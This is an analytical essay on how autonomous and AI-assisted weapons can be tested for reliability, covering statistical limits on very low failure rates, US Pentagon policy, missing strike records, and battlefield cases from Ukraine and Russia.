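Testers need far fewer trials to measure average reliability. They can pick 3,000 cases at random, weighting each combination by how often the weapon will meet it. If the weapon passes them all, its average failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if the combinations are equally common, any particular one has only about a 5 percent chance of appearing in the sample. An army can tolerate a weakness that arises by chance once in 59,049 engagements, unless an opponent discovers the combination that causes it and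 can recreate it every time.

A carefully chosen set of 27 tests can include every possible pair of levels, such as frozen ground with a head-on view, the pair that made the invented tank classifier fail. Those tests could still miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, or one that occurs only some of the time.

Testers cannot sample countermeasures that nobody has invented yet, but they can hire a team to play the opponent and fix any weakness it finds before a war. If the team finds nothing in a month, that is some evidence about what a similar team could do in a month. It is weaker evidence about a wartime enemy, which may have more people, several years and captured weapons to study.

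### The classic results on very low failure rates

Aircraft designers have faced a stricter version of this problem for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers systems that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect a single failure. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

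Testers could also try to extrapolate from the way repairs improve a program. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs. But the last bugs would show up so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

The same difficulty applies to any forecast that AI weapons will become extremely reliable. The forecast may be right, but confirming each tenfold fall in the error rate requires ten times as many trials.

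In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how likely a system that has not yet failed is to keep working. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a probability of t/(t + s) of running another s hours without failing. By the same reasoning, a weapon with 1,000 clean engagements has only about an even chance of completing the next 1,000 without a failure. Other evidence, such as experience with similar systems, can justify a better forecast, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think it could support reliability claims as strong as those made for aircraft.

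Engineers broadly accept this limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that demonstrating extremely high reliability by statistical testing is very difficult. Strigini (2025) writes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses have often led to the wrong conclusion that accidents were unlikely enough to authorise a system's operation.

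Weapons testing can still be useful despite these results, because few weapons need to be as reliable as an airliner's controls. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could test a system to the one-in-a-billion standard in about 1.3 years if it handles only one input a day and they can check each input in a tenth of a second. An air-defence battery that rarely has to decide whether to fire is closer to this case than a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second. But testers also have to know the right answer for every input, and working that out usually takes longer than running the software.

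When a campaign involves many attacks, the acceptable error rate can still be very low. For a campaign of 13,000 strikes to have fewer than one expected misidentification, the error rate must be below 1 in 13,000. Showing that would take about 39,000 trials without a misidentification.

### US rules and the capacity to apply them

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Testers must check that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against an adaptive opponent using plausible countermeasures (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks don't need this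 review.

The directive does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of trials. One official could approve a weapon after 60 error-free trials while another demanded 3,000, and both would be following the rules. The rules may also change often, since the president's June 2026 memorandum requires a review every year after the first update (CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*).

Demand for evidence is likely to grow. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI did not select or strike targets by itself.

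The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in how the Pentagon prepares for such systems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the office's October survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. The division that teaches the guidelines could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

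Pentagon leaders are also changing who does the testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that a joint task force will handle operational testing of autonomous systems, while a Senate proposal would give a new robotics command authority to run its own tests. Testers inside such a command would understand how troops use the weapons, but their commander would face pressure to field them quickly, which would make an outside check more valuable.

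In August 2026, Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* criticised the way companies test AI. The paper is about AI that helps people choose targets, not weapons that attack alone. Companies mostly test their models on fixed sets of questions, without the time pressure and chain of command of a military headquarters. A model that does well in such a test may do worse when officers have seconds to check each of thousands of suggestions. Shoker and Dorsey therefore want tests of the whole system, including the data, screens, operators and pace of work.

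The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025, helped develop an AI assistant and a map layer showing civilian surroundings. The Pentagon reported that these tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure. Even if it is right, it does not show whether the faster checks caught as many mistakes as the slower ones.

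Shoker and Dorsey argue that states should prove before deployment that their systems can operate within the law. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, goes further, arguing that lethal autonomous weapons are illegal until adequate research and testing show that they comply with the laws of war. Placing the burden of proof on states is reasonable, since they have the weapons and the test results. But the requirement means little until someone specifies the acceptable failure rate, the conditions and the level of confidence. Without these, it could mean anything from proving that a weapon never fails, which is impossible, to showing that it works in one demonstration, which is easy.

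### Missing records of AI in strikes

Combat could supply more trials of AI than any test range, but the US military does not always know which strikes to count as trials. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that machine-learning software had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing nearby. The United States later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally.

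Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI had caused the mistake. A military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets.

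Without a record of which targets AI helped choose, nobody can calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes. In a hypothetical campaign of 1,000 strikes, AI helped choose 600 targets, and 20 strikes were wrong. If AI helped choose 15 of the 20 wrong targets, the error rate was 2.5 percent for AI-assisted strikes and 1.25 percent for the others. If it helped choose only five, the rates were 0.8 percent and 3.75 percent. The total is 20 mistakes in both cases, so it cannot show whether AI made targeting better or worse.

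Even complete records would not make the comparison entirely fair, because commanders might use AI mainly for harder or more urgent targets. The records would also have to include conditions such as terrain and weather. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape quickly.

Keeping better records looks feasible. The US agency that analyses satellite images already attaches a standard notice to AI-produced intelligence, according to Airwars. The military could keep such a notice with each target until after the strike. A Senate committee has backed rules that would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). To settle cases like al-Rawi's, the requirement would also have to cover software that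 only advises human officers.

### Evidence from outside the test range

Simulation is the cheapest way to get more trials. A computer that runs 1,000 simulated engagements a second could complete all 177 million in about two days. Browne and Bailey expect that AI may need thousands of simulated missions, and think modern simulators make this practical. The difficulty is that a simulation may differ from the real world:

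real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of cases in which simulation and reality disagree

Testers can estimate how often a simulation disagrees with reality only by running real trials alongside simulated ones. If the results agree in all 60 of 60 real trials, testers can conclude from the 3/n rule that they disagree in less than about 5 percent of cases. So even after 177 million simulated runs without a failure, testers could claim only that the weapon's real failure rate was below about 5 percent. Simulation is more useful for finding faults, because one simulated failure can show engineers which combination to try on the range.

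Evidence can also carry over from an earlier version of the weapon. Suppose the old version failed once in 1,000 engagements, and one major software update in ten introduces a fault that causes failures in 5 percent of engagements. Just after an update, the expected failure rate is about 0.6 percent, six times the old rate. If the new version then completes 60 trials without a failure, the expected rate falls to 0.13 percent. Sixty trials is far fewer than the 3,000 that testers would need if they knew nothing about the weapon. But a smaller fault, one that raised the failure rate only to 1 percent, would have a better-than-even chance of going undetected in all 60 trials.

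The Pentagon adopted a version of this approach for weapons that defend against drones. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered approving officials to use test results from other services and agencies when commanders face the same threat (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant temporary approval. According to the department's announcement, they must also treat delay as an operational risk (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*).

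Counting delay as a risk is sensible, since a base without defences may lose soldiers while officials wait for another test. The policy is less convincing when it treats evidence from one place as valid in another. A jammer or gun that performed safely over a desert range could endanger aircraft near a busy airport, even when used against the same drones. The size of this risk depends largely on what officials count as a material change.

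Combat provides real targets, real weather and opponents who are trying to win. Airwars reported that an American commander, whose unit was later responsible for the February 2024 strikes, called the war in Ukraine "our laboratory". Maven had mixed results in trials there, hindered by things such as snow, dense foliage and decoys. A test range might have missed those problems. But combat is a poor test if nobody checks what the weapon hit, and the weapon's mistakes harm people who never agreed to take part.

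Even a large number of combat trials can mislead when the opponent adapts. Ukraine's report on the Excalibur shell covered nearly 3,000 shots, about as many as the 3/n rule requires for a rate of 1 in 1,000. But the hit rate collapsed while Ukraine was firing them, so the average over all the shots would have been a poor guide to the next one.

Monitoring in service can catch such a decline, but only after some failures. Suppose a weapon's misidentification rate rises from 1 to 5 percent. Using Wald's test with a 1 percent error rate, detecting the change would take roughly 110 engagements, including five or six attacks on the wrong target. At ten engagements an hour, that would take 11 hours if each result were known immediately. If reviews take months, as after the strike on Minab, the weapon could attack many more wrong targets before anyone noticed.

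The most convincing way to make testing manageable is to use the weapon only in conditions that testers have covered. If the rules of use fix six of the ten conditions, only 81 of the 59,049 combinations remain. Testing each of these 60 times would take 4,860 trials, compared with about 3.5 million for the full set. If no trial failed, the results would show a failure rate below about 5 percent for each combination. A gun that defends ships on the open sea might fit such limits.

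If a gun may be used only in the conditions it was tested in, an opponent who learns those limits can attack outside them, perhaps in weather in which the gun is not allowed to fire. Commanders must also respect the limits under pressure, because the test results don't apply outside them.

### Weapons that keep learning

Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stay the same until engineers update them, but a continual-learning system keeps adjusting itself after deployment. Homeland Security News Wire points out that certification establishes what a system can do at one time under specified conditions, so the certification becomes less meaningful as the system changes.

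Suppose a weapon adjusts itself after every 100 engagements. Each version then has at most 100 failure-free engagements on record, so nobody can use the 3/n rule alone to show that the current version's failure rate is below about 3 percent. If 1,000 drones each learn from their own missions, they may all come to behave differently, which makes a test of one weaker evidence about the rest. An opponent could also interfere with what they learn, for example by repeatedly showing them harmless decoys that look like tanks until they begin to ignore real ones.

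Earlier test results still have some value if each adjustment is small, and engineers can limit how much the system changes. But many small adjustments can add up to a large one. US policy requires new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon operates, according to the Congressional Research Service. An army that followed this rule strictly could not let a weapon rewrite its own targeting software during a mission.

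The army could instead collect data from the field, retrain one central version, test it and then send it to every weapon. This keeps much of the benefit of learning and lets engineers restore the old version if the new one fails, but it forces the army to choose between updating quickly and testing thoroughly. If testers can run 200 independent trials a week, updating every three weeks allows at most 600 trials per version, enough to show a failure rate below 0.5 percent. Updating every 12 weeks would allow 2,400 trials, enough to show a rate below about 0.13 percent. But against the opponent who needs six weeks to adapt, the longer interval would cut the weapon's average hit rate by more than half.

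## Whether reliability is what limits autonomous weapons

Thorough testing is worth the delay only if unreliability is the binding constraint, meaning the factor that limits a weapon's performance now, so that improving anything else adds little. An army that has too few drones, or that loses radio contact with most of them, may gain little from a better targeting program.

To find the main limit on a weapon system, one can ask whether doubling reliability would change the results more than doubling speed, numbers or communications. Doubling reliability here means halving the share of failures, since a weapon that works 90 percent of the time cannot work twice as often. Suppose a unit's scouts find 60 targets a day, but the unit gets only 30 drones a day, each with a 40 percent chance of hitting. It hits 12 targets a day, and would still hit 12 if the scouts worked twice as fast. Halving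 the misses would raise that to 21, and doubling the supply of drones would raise it to 24, so the supply of drones is the main limit. If the scouts found only 30 targets a day, the extra drones would have to go to targets that already had one. Doubling the supply would then raise the number of targets hit to about 19, fewer than the 21 from halving the misses, so accuracy would be the main limit.

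When the failures are misidentifications, the answer follows from the break-even formula. With an error rate q, each engagement is worth G − q(G + L) on average, where G is the gain from a correct engagement and L the loss from a wrong one. Doubling the number of engagements adds that amount again, while halving the error rate adds q(G + L)/2. Halving the error rate therefore adds more when:

q > (2/3) × G/(G + L)

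If a correct engagement gains G and a mistaken one loses L, a weapon breaks even at an error rate of G/(G + L). Once the error rate exceeds two-thirds of that level, halving the errors adds more than doubling the engagements, so reliability matters more than speed or numbers. If L is 19G, the weapon breaks even at an error rate of 5 percent, and reliability starts to matter more at about 3.3 percent. At an error rate of 2 percent, doubling the engagements adds 0.6G for each original engagement, and halving the errors adds 0.2G. At 4 percent, the corresponding gains are 0.2G and 0.4G.

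### Rival explanations for slow adoption

Horowitz thinks reliability is decisive. He told Schneider that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do, and that an unreliable or unsafe weapon by definition does not work well. Commanders and operators whose lives depend on a weapon therefore have a strong reason to make sure it works. This argument is convincing for failures that hurt the user. An operator soon stops trusting a drone that flies back into its own base, but may never learn that a drone a hundred miles away has hit a civilian lorry. Horowitz also said that the incentives of soldiers in the field do not necessarily apply to senior leaders, who he fears may trust AI tools too much.

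Scharre gives a different answer in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), written for CNAS, the Washington think tank where he works. He calls it a fallacy that policies or ethical worries are holding back military AI in the United States, and instead blames rigid bureaucracies, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change.

However, one of his own examples supports Horowitz. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were involved in both decisions, but automation was part of the reason they didn't understand what the system was doing. After the second incident, the US military in effect took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. It lost the use of a weapon it had already bought and deployed because of two misidentifications, and faster purchasing would not have helped.

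Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. One of his examples is the US Army's new fitness test, which the Army began developing in 2013 and did not finalize until June 2025. AI reliability played no part in that delay, so it is a good reason to expect slow adoption even of autonomous weapons that work.

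Steckler argues that a total war against an equal opponent would reduce most of the obstacles to autonomous weapons, but that some technical and industrial ones would remain. Ukraine comes close to this situation, because it is fighting for its survival and adopts new drones quickly. Yet Steckler wrote in August 2026 that uncrewed systems still needed at least one human pilot, and often a crew. Bureaucracy is therefore unlikely to be the only obstacle.

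Limited onboard computing may also hold autonomous weapons back. According to Steckler, the best object detectors that run on small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Additional sensors help a drone navigate without GPS, but they add weight and use power, and a small expendable drone has little capacity for either. The computing limit is itself partly a reliability problem, because a drone with a more powerful computer could run a more accurate program. Slow testing overlaps with reliability too, because officials hold back weapons whose performance they doubt.

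Production also limits autonomous weapons, because even perfect targeting software is useless without drones to run it on. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed vehicles a year. Steckler writes that the United States could not make autonomous drones in such quantities without alternatives to Chinese components, and that those alternatives do not yet exist.

The air war against Iran offers a rough test of whether speed was the constraint. Steckler cites an official at the US agency that analyses satellite images, who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. The 13,000 strikes of the first 38 days averaged about 340 a day. If both figures count the same kind of target, the military could process nearly 15 times as many targets as it struck, and doubling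 the processing speed would have changed little. The comparison is loose, since one figure is a capacity and the other an average. Steckler adds that faster and more numerous strikes did not bring strategic success, so the number of strikes may not have limited the campaign either.

### Replacing accuracy with numbers

An army can make up for poor accuracy by sending more drones. If each drone hits with probability h, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of n drones hits is:

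1 − (1 − h)^n

Four drones that each hit 40 percent of the time have an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.6^4) of at least one hit. A single drone would need an 87 percent hit rate to do as well, so the less accurate drones are the better purchase if each costs less than a quarter as much. An army that launches them one at a time and stops after the first hit will use 2.2 of the four on average, but the attack takes longer.

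The table gives the chance of at least one hit for three hit rates:

| Hit rate of each drone | 1 drone | 2 drones | 4 drones | 8 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 28% | 48% | 73% |
| 40% | 40% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 94% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

The rates of 15 and 75 percent are close to figures from Ukraine. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes a CSIS study of software that guides a drone over the last part of its flight. The software raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones could often do the work of eight or nine. Steckler describes the same figures as the share of drones that reach their targets, but adds that the strikes are still not very precise. The share that destroy their targets is therefore probably lower.

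This software is cheap. A guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs between $50 and $100 according to The Decoder, and $300 according to Steckler. Even at the higher price, adding it to a hypothetical $500 drone would cut the cost of each hit from about $3,300 to about $1,100. An army does not always have to choose between accuracy and numbers, because a cheap improvement in accuracy lets it hit more targets with the drones it already has.

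Sending more drones helps much less when they fail together. Suppose jamming stops every drone in half of all attacks, and each drone has an 80 percent chance of hitting in the other half. The average hit rate is still 40 percent, but four drones now have only about a 50 percent chance of at least one hit, and sending 100 would barely raise it.

Sending more drones also multiplies misidentifications. Suppose an army can send either one accurate drone or four cheap ones, and that the drones choose their own targets. The accurate drone hits the right target 87 percent of the time, and each cheap drone hits it 40 percent of the time. Drones of both types attack something else 5 percent of the time. Over 100 missions, either method hits the right target in about 87, but the accurate drones make about five wrong attacks and the cheap ones make about 20.

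If a person chooses one target for all four cheap drones and is wrong 5 percent of the time, only five missions in 100 go wrong. In those five, four drones are more likely than one to destroy the wrong object, but they all attack the same one. Using many drones is therefore much safer for everyone nearby when the drones don't choose their own targets.

Oleksandr Syrskyi, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, claimed more than 437,000 drone missions and more than 200,000 verified hits on targets in June 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Сирський про ефективність безпілотників*. These are one side's figures, and dividing hits by missions does not give a hit rate, since some missions may have been for reconnaissance. If drones had chosen their own targets on that many missions and attacked the wrong thing on 1 percent of them, they would have made about 4,400 wrong attacks in a month.

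### Whether militaries wait for reliability

If Horowitz is right about incentives, armed forces should hold back autonomous weapons until they work well. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January emphasizes speed instead. Hegseth wrote in it that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He told commanders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without defining alignment. He also ordered them to eliminate "blockers" in testing, certification, contracting and hiring. A new board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute, and troops were to receive the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

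Hegseth also told officials to measure success by tracking how fast they deploy AI, how long each operational cycle takes, how much people use the systems, and how that use affects missions. He did not ask for error rates. Mission impact might capture some failures, but a targeting tool that thousands of officers use every day would score well on usage even if it often misled them.

Other statements from Pentagon leaders had the same emphasis. Hegseth said the department now treated barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Emil Michael said "speed defines victory in the AI era", ExecutiveGov reported.

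Hegseth's approach could improve reliability. He wants troops to try systems in the field, report problems within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. This may make a weapon more resistant to jamming than a year on a test range would. It seems less likely to reduce misidentifications, which an army may take months to discover or never notice. The strategy covers everything from office software to battle management, and its unclassified text does not order anyone to field weapons that choose their own targets. It is good evidence that Pentagon leaders see procedure as the limiting factor, but it does not show that they have accepted unreliable weapons.

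Ukraine may have gone further. The report of 10 June 2026 about ten "Terminator" drones concerned a test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the drone developer's claim. Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that can select and attack targets without a person. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and found no such systems on the battlefield in the study that Steckler dates to March 2025, though it could have missed a single unpublicised test.

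Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds that the test was a one-off, that it reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, and that the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. If that is right, the drones did not have to tell soldiers from civilians. Their users had dealt with misidentification by picking a place where they expected to find only enemies, so software with a modest ability to recognize targets might have been good enough.

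There is more physical evidence about the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, explains why Ukrainian investigators think that no person was guiding it. The drone apparently had no antenna, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its Nvidia computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could view its stored images of the terrain. They said its code also showed what kinds of object it had been trained to attack. They believe that an operator picked the petrol station and that the drone was meant to find a propane tank there by itself.

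Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the lack of an antenna would not prove autonomous targeting, because a drone without one could be following a programmed route. The evidence for autonomous targeting is therefore mainly the code, and the published account of the code comes from Ukrainian experts, whose country is at war with Russia. Times reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer in their photographs was its product. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, accordingly wrote that experts believe the deaths are the first that Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

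If the investigators are right, Russia used an AI-controlled drone before it was reliable. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone missed its target because it failed to get around a building. Some of the other drones in the attack did not explode. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia, an inhabited city, since May. Russia could also get the computer modules it needed. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but resellers do, for only a few hundred dollars each.

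Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says the country is running its own tests in Crimea of AI that selects targets independently. Meduza wrote that nobody had reported any deaths from the tests by late August.

These cases are consistent with a narrower version of Horowitz's argument, that militaries avoid failures they consider serious losses. The United States stopped using the Patriot after it shot down friendly aircraft. In Zaporizhzhia, Russia lost a cheap drone, and its commanders apparently gave little weight to the deaths of three Ukrainian civilians. L in the break-even formula was therefore small for them, so they could accept a weapon that often failed.

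Some evidence also suggests caution. According to The Decoder, the Ukrainian armed forces bought 10,000 drones with AI in 2024, when Ukraine produced about two million drones in total. Syrskyi said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but that "it can make mistakes". Mistrust may therefore explain part of the slow change, but so could the shortage of suitable hardware and software in 2024.

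### What binds in each task

What limits an autonomous weapon depends on the task, as three examples with invented figures show. In missile defence, 12 missiles approach a ship whose gun has time to engage four and stops 80 percent of those it engages. In the final approach to a target that a person has chosen, an army has 100 drones and plenty of targets. In the search for targets among civilians, drones make 100 attacks an hour, 2 percent of them on the wrong target, and the loss from a wrong attack is 99 times the gain from a correct one.

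| Task and result | Now | Speed doubled | Numbers doubled | Failures halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence: missiles stopped | 3.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Final approach without guidance software: hits | 15 | 15 | 30 | 58 |
| Final approach with guidance software: hits | 75 | 75 | 150 | 88 |
| Search among civilians: net value per hour | −100G | −200G | −200G | 0 |

In missile defence, the ship gains most from a faster gun or a second gun, because most of the missiles arrive before the first gun can engage them. Even if only four missiles came, a gun that was twice as fast could fire again at any it had missed and would stop 3.84 of them on average, compared with 3.6 for a gun that missed half as often. This assumes that the second shot is independent of the first. If the gun missed because it failed to recognise a new type of missile, firing again will not help.

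Ukraine is expanding its use of autonomous interceptors against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against its cities. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that one system automates 95 percent of the interception process and has worked in combat. That figure is the share of the work that is automated, not the share of Shaheds brought down. Automation lets each crew handle more attackers, which matters most when they arrive in large numbers. But when friendly or civilian aircraft share the sky, reliability can quickly become the limiting factor, as it did for the Patriot.

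In Ukraine, communications limited drones on their final approach. Jamming broke the radio link just before impact, and many pilots lacked the skill to hit the target. Guidance software removes the need for the link over that stretch. Some units solved the same problem without AI by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable. Once most drones reach their targets, an army gains more from building extra drones than from making each one more accurate. A better image classifier would add little because a person has already chosen the target, although that person can still be wrong.

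Reliability is the limit when drones search for targets among civilians. In the table, doubling speed or numbers doubles the loss, while halving the errors lets the weapon break even. A better communications link could have the same effect if it let a person check each target and catch half of the mistakes, but the enemy will try to jam it. More time to check each target would also help. The Decoder reports that automatic recognition in Ukraine now works at an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour therefore has about 36 seconds instead of 11.

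Some Ukrainian weapons are close to this kind of search. Nick Brown, an analyst at the defence publisher Janes, said Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The drones' software was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. It is unclear from his description whether a person approves each attack. Recent targets include supply vehicles, which can be harder than tanks to distinguish from civilian traffic.

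The result for this task depends on how much the attacker cares about the people it might hit. If it considers a wrong attack only as bad as losing one correct attack (L equal to G), the same drones with a 2 percent error rate are worth 96G an hour. Doubling the number of drones raises that to 192G, while halving the error rate instead raises it only to 98G. That attacker would do better to buy more drones than to make them more reliable.
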